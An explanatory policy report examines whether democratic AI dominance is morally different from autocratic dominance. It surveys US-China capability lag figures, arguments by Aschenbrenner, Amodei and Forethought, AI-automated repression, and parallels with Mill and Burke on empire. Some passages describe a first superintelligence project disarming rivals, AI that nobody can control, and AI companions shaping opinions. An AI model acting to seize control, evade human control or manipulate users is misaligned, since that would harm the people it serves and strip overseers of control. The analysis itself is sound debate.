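# Whether AI dominance by democracies is morally different from autocratic dominance

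## What the question asks and how things stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. The United States is a democracy and China is a one-party state, and many AI developers and officials, most of them American, think this difference matters greatly morally. They think a democracy, or a group of democracies, may rightly seek a commanding lead in AI (some say it must), but that the same lead would be a catastrophe if an autocracy held it. Critics question whether Americans' ability to vote does anything for people outside the United States.

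Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead because the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will help determine "whose security it protects, and whose interests it ultimately serves". Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms it wants to hold back, so it has a stake in readers agreeing. Suppose a reader in Nairobi or Jakarta sets that aside. Whether the United States or China wins, she will have had no part in choosing its government and will have no way to vote it out. Should she still care which one wins? If so, is that only because one of them would probably treat her better?

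### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. Dominance is a state's or bloc's overwhelming superiority in power, however it uses that power. Political philosophers in the republican tradition use the similar word "domination" to mean being subject to a power that one cannot control, even if nobody ever uses it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder control everyone else, whether or not it chooses to.

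In this report, a democracy is a state whose citizens choose and remove their government in competitive elections, and whose laws limit what that government may do between elections. In an autocracy, neither elections nor laws effectively constrain the ruler or ruling party. Only citizens vote, but a legal limit, such as a ban on torture that courts enforce, could in principle also protect foreigners. Whether it does in practice is an empirical question. Real states can also fall between the two types, and they can become more or less democratic over time.

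### How much superiority

People who talk of "winning" in AI mean quite different amounts of power. The smallest is enough to defend oneself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes democracies will have the strength "to avoid being undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies". A larger lead would let its holder bargain from strength. Anthropic wants American labs to be 12 to 24 months ahead, and it calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. The largest lead, a decisive strategic advantage, would be enough to control everyone.

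Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes what control might involve. The first project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might automate more than 99% of the economy and quickly raise its own army. It might disarm every other military without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative but plausible.

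It matters a good deal which of these amounts is at issue. Hardly anyone thinks a state needs special moral credentials to be entitled to protect itself from conquest, and China can claim that right as readily as the United States can. A democracy's supposed privilege becomes relevant only when its lead is big enough to let it dictate terms to others.

The amounts are hard to separate. In the same sentence, Amodei hopes for safety from conquest and hopes that democracies can turn their AI superiority into "a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. China would get non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for an arrangement that stops the technology from spreading. This is bargaining, but it relies on the power to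 control China, which would negotiate because it knew that it would otherwise lose. After signing, China would depend on American goodwill for the non-interference.

No one seems to have said where a democratic lead should stop growing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A country that follows that rule could move from defending itself to controlling others without ever deciding to.

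### Better treatment, or a better right to rule

A democratic victory might differ from an autocratic one in what the winner is likely to do. Perhaps a democracy would be less inclined to spy on foreigners, seize their resources or overthrow their governments. These are predictions, so evidence can count for or against them.

The two victories might also differ in legitimacy, meaning whether the winner holds its power rightfully. If Washington and Beijing would treat Kenya in exactly the same way, someone who cares only about consequences would find no difference between them. Someone who cares about legitimacy could still say that an elected government has a right to its power that a self-appointed one lacks. American voters can authorise their government to act for Americans, but it is much less obvious that they can authorise it to set the terms on which Kenyans live. An argument that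 they can needs a further premise.

Many writers don't separate the two kinds of claim. Forethought, for example, prefers that governments rather than companies lead the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the tasks people do). One reason it gives is that democratic governance is the best approach to political power tried so far. Another is that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise such power. The first reason could apply to people everywhere, but the second applies only to the government's own citizens.

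### Different answers for different people

The comparison can come out differently for the dominant state's own citizens, for the citizens of its allies, and for everyone else.

The difference is greatest for the dominant state's own citizens. Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, could vote out a government that abused a decisive advantage, provided that elections still worked and that the government, rather than a company or a general, was in control.

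Citizens of allied countries have no vote in Washington either, but their governments may be able to withhold chip technology. Anthropic credits firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, alongside American ones, with the technology in the most advanced chips. Forethought thinks other countries might preserve a balance of power by threatening to cut off essential chipmaking components or to go to war. An ally might also get a formal share in decisions as a member of a democratic bloc, a coalition of democracies that pools or coordinates its AI, chips and defence. Such a bloc is usually imagined as led by the United States.

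Everyone else is an outsider, with no vote in the dominant state and often no other way to influence it. Most of the world's population would be outsiders, including the citizens of whichever rival loses. The most obvious difference between democracy and autocracy is that citizens of a democracy can vote their government out, but an outsider can remove neither the American government nor the Chinese one. If a democratic victory is better for her, it must be better indirectly, through laws that happen to cover her, a press that reports what the government does abroad, or voters who care how it treats foreigners.

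An argument from Forethought shows how easily the groups get blurred. Forethought recommends that a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries together, govern the first AGI project, partly because a global arrangement would require the United States to give up more power than it is likely to accept. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people who count by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

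This is a fair point about how many outlooks will shape the long-term future, but it offers less comfort to our outsider in Jakarta. Unless her government joins the coalition, she is among the people whom the last order of magnitude would have brought in, so she has no say under either a single ruler or a coalition representing a hundred million foreigners. Forethought does want non-members to receive major benefits and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty. That would improve the consequences for her but would not give her a share in the decisions.

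### Who has frontier AI now

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. Other democracies are some way behind. Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored about 135 on the index, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs pursuing the frontier. For now, then, the United States is nearly the only democracy building frontier models, though it relies on several other democracies for chips.

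Estimates of China's lag describe how long ago the most advanced American models were as capable as a leading Chinese model is today. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has estimated the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April (CAISI 2026), and for GLM-5.2, in its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Indian broadcaster NDTV has reported an estimate by CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Alexander Barry, gives a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor. Several of these estimates cover only cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Several also cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese labs release their models this way.

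| Source and measure | Lag in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) | Models from 2023 to December 2025 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 | April 2026 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 | July 2026 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 | July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV, open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) | 2026, after GLM-5.2's release |
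| Barry, GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 | Undated, after the CAISI reports |

The GLM-5.2 figures are the gaps between release dates. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

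Other reports make the gap look much smaller. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. That headline was premature, at least for cyber skills, which the British and American institutes tested in a joint report a week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. On 41 exercises in exploiting a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

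*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This need not contradict a lag of half a year, because a comparison based mainly on tests where every good model scores close to 100% will show almost no gap. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 80.1%.

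The American lead could be larger than the table suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts that China lags by six to seven months but would add perhaps two more, because American labs often wait months to release their best models. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not closely follow American ones, for example by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The think tank IFP estimates that American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese labs, a figure that ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both repeat.

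The newest comparison is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an undated article that looks back on events of October 2026. It gives the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. A recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The article also projects that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes on chip rental and labs guard against distillation. Only months before, the British institute's figures had suggested that the gap was narrowing. A lag of roughly four to eight months is a reasonable summary of 2026 so far, but it would be rash to claim a trend.

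### A decisive advantage is a forecast

Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage today. People disagree about whether a lead of some months could turn into one, and Amadori and colleagues sort them into three camps.

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research. Each generation of systems would then build the next one faster, so a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader could use that lead to build weapons that easily neutralise every rival's defences. Aschenbrenner thinks that in such a period a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Believers in the extinction doctrine accept much of this account of the pace but deny that anyone will be able to control the result. If they are right, no government ends up holding the power, and it hardly matters which country built the AI. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large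 share of human work without giving any one state the means to prevail over all the others.

Forethought thinks a rapid, self-reinforcing surge in AI ability is fairly likely. But it says that whether the surge produces a decisive advantage depends on how fast it goes, how long it lasts and how far one project can carry it without outside help, and it acknowledges that all of these are unknown. Anthropic's position is less clear. It describes an ongoing contest for advantage and rejects the image of a race with a finish line, but it also expects an advantage in computing power to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself".

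The Chinese government may not be running the race that the dominance doctrine describes. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan stated that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than to reach AGI. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. A state with those aims might never seek control over everyone, but it could still use a lead well short of decisive to put heavy pressure on its neighbours, as could a democracy.

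## The case that democracies must lead in AI

People who want democracies to lead in AI can accept that China's aims may be modest. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for democratic leadership in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he doesn't want to rely on that. His argument, like later ones by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is about what a ruler with advanced AI could do and how hard it would be to stop him.

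Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever has it overwhelming power over those who don't.
2. Somebody will build it soon.
3. It will let rulers do without the soldiers, police and officials they now need, so an autocracy that had it might never fall.
4. Democracies are better restrained than autocracies in how they use power.
5. No reliable agreement to stop building it is available.
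6. So democracies should get there first and stay ahead.

Nearly every step before the conclusion is a factual claim or a forecast. The claim about restraint is partly moral, because it depends on which uses of power count as abuses. The conclusion is entirely moral, so it needs moral premises as well as forecasts. One is that a lasting autocracy would be bad enough to justify large sacrifices and risks to prevent it. Another is that a country may put others in its power to keep a worse ruler from doing so. Most readers will accept that a lasting autocracy would be terrible, but the second premise is much more contested.

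### Overwhelming power, and soon

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

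How much a lead matters depends on that rate of conversion. If progress runs at ten times its usual speed, a three-year lead equals thirty years of ordinary progress, but the present American lead of roughly four to eight months equals only about three to seven years. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive concerns the fastest stretch, when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Nobody has yet observed military technology speeding up this much.

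Amodei describes advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," meaning millions of copies of a model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty, because a state that can destroy its attacker's cities doesn't need to match the attacker's drones. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He is less sure than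 Aschenbrenner and says deterrence may still work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. A strategist in Beijing could use the same argument from caution to explain why China can't tolerate an American lead.

Amodei wrote that such AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. As evidence, he cites more than a decade of steady improvement as developers added computing power, and AI already writing much of Anthropic's code. He thinks the method for building it is so simple that if one company declined, others would build it nearly as fast.

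Amodei's case for export controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. He wants to deny China advanced chips because China is several years behind in making them in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, China might have its own chips by then, and export controls would achieve much less.

So far, Aschenbrenner has predicted the technology better than how democracies will respond to it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found his predictions with dates attached more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and noted that the United States had loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected a security crackdown.

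### Rulers who need no enforcers

To repress a country, a dictator needs police to make arrests, soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to keep the files. Any of them may refuse an order, leak it or join the other side, and if enough of them do so at once, the regime falls. Amodei argues that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often balk at cruelty, and that an autocracy with powerful AI would have no such limit. Anthropic gives this as a main reason to fear Chinese leadership in AI.

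Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator might use AI to stay in power. Millions of robots would police the population, AI systems loyal to the dictator would assess each citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors would expose anyone who hid it. If the robots obeyed him perfectly, he would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular uprising. Amodei adds that an AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. He also imagines personal AI companions that shape their users' opinions over years.

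This argument does more than any other to make an autocratic victory look like a catastrophe. People under earlier tyrannies could hope that they, or at least their grandchildren, would outlive the regime. If AI rules out every way such regimes have ended, a single one could last as long as humanity does.

The evidence so far supports a weaker claim. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. This is good evidence that AI lets each officer control more people. But the agencies still used officers, and no state has yet shown that it can do without them.

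For the dictatorship to be permanent, the AI would also have to stay obedient, and the dictator's power would have to pass intact to an heir when he died. Amodei thinks AI may greatly lengthen human life, but that would only delay the succession. "Permanent" may therefore be too strong, although a police state that lasted three centuries would still be very bad.

The argument also applies to democracies, which are protected by soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey orders that trained people would be more likely to reject. As AI gets better at replacing enforcers, it becomes less safe to assume that an elected government will stay within its limits.

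### Why trust democracies more

Advocates of democratic leadership spend much less effort showing that democracies are restrained than showing that the CCP is not. Aschenbrenner lists the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. Altman's Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) predicted that authoritarian governments with an AI lead would make foreign companies hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. These points count heavily against the CCP leading in AI, but they are weak evidence of how democracies would behave with the same power.

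Aschenbrenner does offer a positive reason. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so he wants institutions that can experiment, notice mistakes and change course. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his plan for humanity and never have to reconsider it.

This argument seems to merit more attention than the claim that democracies have better values, since it doesn't require Americans to be kinder or wiser than anyone else. But it also counts against complete dominance by a democracy. If nobody knows the right values, there is reason to keep many independent societies going, and a completely dominant democracy could override them all. Its voters would probably correct mistakes that hurt them, but they might be slower to notice mistakes that hurt people in other countries, such as Indonesia.

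### Why not agree to stop

If the danger is so great, why should anyone build the technology? Altman wrote that "there is no third option" besides AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians (quoted in Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*). This claim needs support, because an agreement not to build the technology would be a third option.

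Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and contrasts it with nuclear arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced destruction. With AI, a secret crash programme lasting months might produce a decisive advantage. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would have to act on the fear that the other would too. Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic world stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a promise to stop. He makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictators fear bioterrorism.

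The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, takes the opposite view. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that the United States and China should cooperate against a technology that could seize control of the future and destroy them both. The two sides disagree partly about whether the winner of a race could control what it builds. If both governments believed that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, neither would gain anything by racing ahead in secret, and an agreement would be much easier to keep. Someone who thinks treaties are hopeless is therefore assuming either that the AI will probably be controllable or that governments will believe it is.

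Amodei's alternative to a treaty is to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies. He thinks this could slow them by a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. But chip controls strong enough to hold China back for years would also help enforce a slowdown, at least until China could make enough chips itself. In January 2026 Amodei proposed using the controls to make a democratic victory safer, though by September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

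Another argument for a lead is that it would give the leading country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner says that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a dangerous point and still be ahead. Anthropic similarly worries that a close race would push companies to skip testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In principle, a large Chinese lead would provide the same extra time, so this argument favours an American lead only if American laboratories would use the time better, as Anthropic believes they would.

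### What the premises would justify

If all the premises are true, it would be terrible for an autocracy to gain a runaway lead, but a balance between two or more AI powers would prevent that too. Amodei replies that the balance might not last, because the leader could pull away, and that even a stable balance could divide the world into spheres like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power free to repress its own people.

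The worry about repression inside autocracies justifies much stronger measures than the worry about conquest. Democracies need strong defences to stop China from conquering its neighbours, but to stop the CCP from automating repression at home, they must either deny it powerful AI indefinitely or become strong enough to dictate how it uses that AI.

A lead of a year or two would not by itself stop the Chinese Communist Party from automating its police. In the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, American laboratories make striking advances in 2028 and China gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030, so the Party could still automate its police after a short delay. Democracies would prevent this only if they used the delay to extract lasting concessions.

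Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem more acutely. The non-interference he would promise China would leave the CCP free to build the robot police state he describes at home, unless the deal denied it the necessary AI. Amodei's position fits the argument about enforcers better, but that is because he asks for more power over other countries. He wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", and he would have democratic intelligence services disrupt autocracies from the inside.

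### How far ahead they want to be

Amodei first set out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by its nature, so people would have to fight for that result. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as leverage and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst enemies would be better off accepting that offer than continuing to compete.

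Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people in the West thought liberal democracy had won for good. Beyond securing existing democracies, he hoped they could provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and so help dissidents everywhere. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy would end in disaster for both sides, reported in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

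By June 2026 Amodei had worked out the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he wants joining to become steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so. He expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

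The table lists these proposals roughly in order of how much superiority they call for. It includes *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's AI strategy.

| Source | Who should lead | Superiority sought | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024, via Ma | A US-led coalition | A continued lead, of no stated size | Spread AI's benefits and set norms |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The US and its allies | 12 to 24 months | Set rules, deter aggression, bargain with Beijing |
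| Amodei, October 2024 | A coalition of democracies | "Robust military superiority" | Set the terms on which AI arrives and promote democracy |
| Amodei, January 2026 | The US and its democratic allies | "Predominance in powerful AI" | Contain autocracies and limit their abuses |
| White House, July 2025 | The US | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance | National security |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US-led alliance of democracies | About two years, or "complete dominance" | Time for safety, then a deal from strength |

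The order depends partly on forecasts. The top of Anthropic's range is 24 months, the same lead Aschenbrenner discusses, yet Anthropic describes a contest without a finish line and Aschenbrenner describes a victory so complete that not even nuclear weapons would help the loser. They disagree about how much advantage a two-year lead would give. Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year gap, and 24 months is two-thirds of that. Someone who expects AI to advance that fast can't consistently describe a two-year lead as a modest goal.

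### American dominance and democratic leadership

The Action Plan has a different goal from the others. In its preface, President Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve and keep global technological dominance, and he doesn't mention democracy. The plan's opening, quoted in Asia Times, declares a race for global dominance that the United States "and its allies" must win. But the plan's stated reasons for wanting to win, which any country could share, are that the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and bring economic and military benefits.

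If a French company overtook every American laboratory, democracies would still be ahead, but American dominance would be over. If the United States kept its lead but stopped holding free elections, it would still have the dominance that the preface calls for, but the democratic argument for it would no longer apply.

The two goals also conflict over selling chips to China. Sales there advance the goal of spreading American technology but defeat the goal of keeping powerful AI from an autocracy. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

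In practice, democratic leadership and American leadership are easy to confuse, because nearly every frontier laboratory in a democracy is American. Anthropic doesn't always distinguish the two. In its hopeful scenario, all the leading laboratories are in the United States, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and the Trump administration's export drive is succeeding. A Kenyan official who reads this could reasonably ask which parts require the leader to be democratic rather than just American.

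### The limits Amodei would set

Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI, but he doesn't think they can simply be trusted with it. He ranks democracies with strong AI second only to the CCP among actors who might misuse AI to seize or entrench power, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which fights disease but can also turn on the body. Democracies normally have safeguards against using the army and intelligence agencies on their own people. AI needs so few operators that it could bypass those safeguards, and he says some are already eroding.

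Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. He mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

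In his June essay, Amodei turned this into proposals for law. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and governments could not use them at home. Congress would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. People facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Most of these measures protect a democracy's own residents, though Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses and would call some of them crimes against humanity.

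These limits make his position more careful than a simple division between good and bad countries, and they make the case for democratic leadership conditional. If democracies can be trusted only after adopting safeguards they still lack, then a country that races to predominance before making those safeguards law takes the risk he warns about.

### What the authors stand to gain

Anthropic, Altman and Aschenbrenner could all profit if governments took their advice. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic also supplies AI to intelligence and defence agencies in the United States and allied democracies, and it wants Washington to promote American AI abroad. Altman asked for far more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needs, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone that the government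 should trust the industry to regulate itself. Aschenbrenner launched an AI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion.

None of this makes the argument false, since whether robots could replace secret police doesn't depend on who raises the question. People who don't sell AI hold similar views. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI, though a military university has interests of its own. Amodei also takes some positions that would constrain his company, such as giving the government power to block unsafe models. It's hard to know how much this counts in his favor, because he reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than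 sixfold in the year it was speaking out against government policy.

An author's motive matters more when readers have to take the author's word. Readers can look up casualties in the Gulf War, but they can't check Amodei's sense, from inside Anthropic, of how quickly the next models are improving. Motive may also affect which alternatives an author takes seriously. All three men conclude that American companies should keep building, and they can reach that conclusion only if no agreement to stop is available. They would lose the most if that premise were false, so it needs the most support from people who would lose nothing by rejecting it.

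## The claim that democracies may rule other peoples for those peoples' benefit

Amodei hopes that democratic superiority in AI would eventually benefit people in autocracies too. Liberal imperialists made a similar promise long before AI. They held that a free country may rule another people in order to improve or free them. The best known of them was the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who also wrote one of the most famous defences of individual freedom. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, the British trading company that governed much of India until 1858, so he too had a stake in what he defended.

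Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner claims that democracies have a right to govern foreigners. But both want democracies to have enough power to do it, and some of Amodei's reasons resemble Mill's.

### Whom Mill would have ruled

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may coerce an adult to prevent harm to others, but never merely for his own good. Mill excludes children from this protection, along with societies he considers still in their childhood. He says despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims to improve them and actually does so, but only until they can improve through free discussion.

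Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, also from 1859, applies the exception to foreign policy. In a passage later published separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill argues that "barbarous" peoples have no right to independence because they won't keep the rules that other nations keep towards them and because foreign rule is likely to do them good. He asks whether Gaul and Spain would really have been better off outside the Roman Empire.

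Mill thought it indefensible, however, to conquer nations that he considered civilised, and he thought a war of aggression to spread an idea was as criminal as one for territory. Even a people rising against its own rulers should usually have to win without foreign help. He thought their willingness to face danger was the only good test of whether they would keep their freedom afterwards, and that the struggle taught them to value it. He allowed a free country to help them if it was defending itself, or if a foreign army suppressed them, as Russia's did when it helped Austria crush the Hungarians.

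Mill's argument for ruling other peoples therefore depends entirely on ranking some of them as barbarians. Hardly anyone in AI policy would describe the Chinese or the Kenyans that way, and without that ranking, Mill's own principles rule out governing either of them for their own good.

### Answering to the wrong voters

Mill didn't think that free institutions at home made Britain a good ruler of India. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he says that governing people who can hold you responsible is completely different from governing them while you answer to somebody else. He calls the second despotism, however free the ruling country is, and adds that "the despotism of twenty millions" is not necessarily better than that of a few people, or of one.

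Mill argued that English voters knew little about India and cared less, so officials could mismanage it badly without their noticing. When voters did interfere, they usually made things worse. They demanded Bible teaching in government schools, which seemed fair to them because it would be optional, but Indian parents would have seen it as an attempt to convert their children. They listened to English settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home and who, in his view, needed restraint more than anyone. Even their sympathy for Indians tended to go to deposed princes and great landholders, who, unlike the poor, could find advocates in London.

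Mill's most uncomfortable example is the Spanish empire in America. The Spanish government sincerely tried to protect native people from the settlers, but failed. Mill suspects it might not even have tried if it had answered to the Spanish public, because they would have sided with the settlers, who were their friends and relations. His general point doesn't depend on this guess. Voters can stop a government from doing things they dislike, but they may not mind what it does to foreigners.

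Mill does credit accountability at home with one benefit, publicity. Officials have to defend themselves in public, and one or two well-informed critics may judge them soundly even if most people can't. This is an advantage over a closed autocracy, and an outsider in Jakarta would have some reason to value it, though it would protect her far less than a vote would.

Mill's remedy was to let a permanent body of experts govern India. The elected government could inspect its work and veto its decisions but not direct it. Its officials would enter young by competitive examination, learn the work in India and rise on merit. They would have no duty except to the people they governed and little chance to profit from misrule. Mill thought the East India Company had come close to this in its last years, and he regretted its abolition.

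These experts would be no more accountable to Indians than English voters were. Mill concedes that truly good government is impossible in such conditions and that everything depends on the quality of the officials. Amodei instead cites the East India Company as a warning about companies that grow powerful enough to capture the state or act like one.

### Burke on power as a trust

Long before Mill defended the Company, the member of Parliament Edmund Burke attacked it while supporting a bill to take India's administration away from it. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, he argued that all political power over other people departs from natural equality, so whoever holds it must ultimately use it for those people's benefit. He considered such power a trust, which the holder must account for and must lose altogether if they stray too far from its purpose. He set four conditions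 for taking powers away from the Company: the matter had to be important, and the abuse had to be great, habitual and incurable under the existing arrangements.

In *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, Burke told Parliament that Indians had been civilised "whilst we were yet in the woods", and he compared their princes to those of Germany in the hope of arousing some sympathy. His argument did not depend on a theory of barbarism. He complained that the East India Company's officials were almost boys, who had no social ties with Indians and wanted only to make a quick fortune. He also said that if Britain could not govern India well without governing itself badly, the two countries should separate.

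*In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020), an admiring commentary, traces benevolent paternalism to this idea of trust. But Burke's idea is at least as much about when paternal power must end. The idea is weakest on accountability. Burke's trustee answers to Parliament, in which no Indian had a vote, so Mill's objection applies directly. The bill's fate supports Mill's objection. Burke complained that the bill's opponents had said nothing about the well-being of Indians, and the House of Lords rejected it after the king let members know that he would regard its supporters as his enemies.

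### Modern defenders and critics

Few Western writers openly defended empire in the decades after most colonies became independent, but the idea returned around the time of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The historian Niall Ferguson argued in *Colossus* (2004) that some countries would do better under a period of American rule, which could supply the law, sound money and honest administration their own governments had not. He doubted that Americans had the attention span for it, a worry close to Mill's about English voters. Michael Ignatieff, a scholar of human rights, made a narrower case in *Empire Lite* (2003). He thought temporary outside power might be the only way to stop the killing and prepare people to govern themselves in places torn apart by war, such as Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

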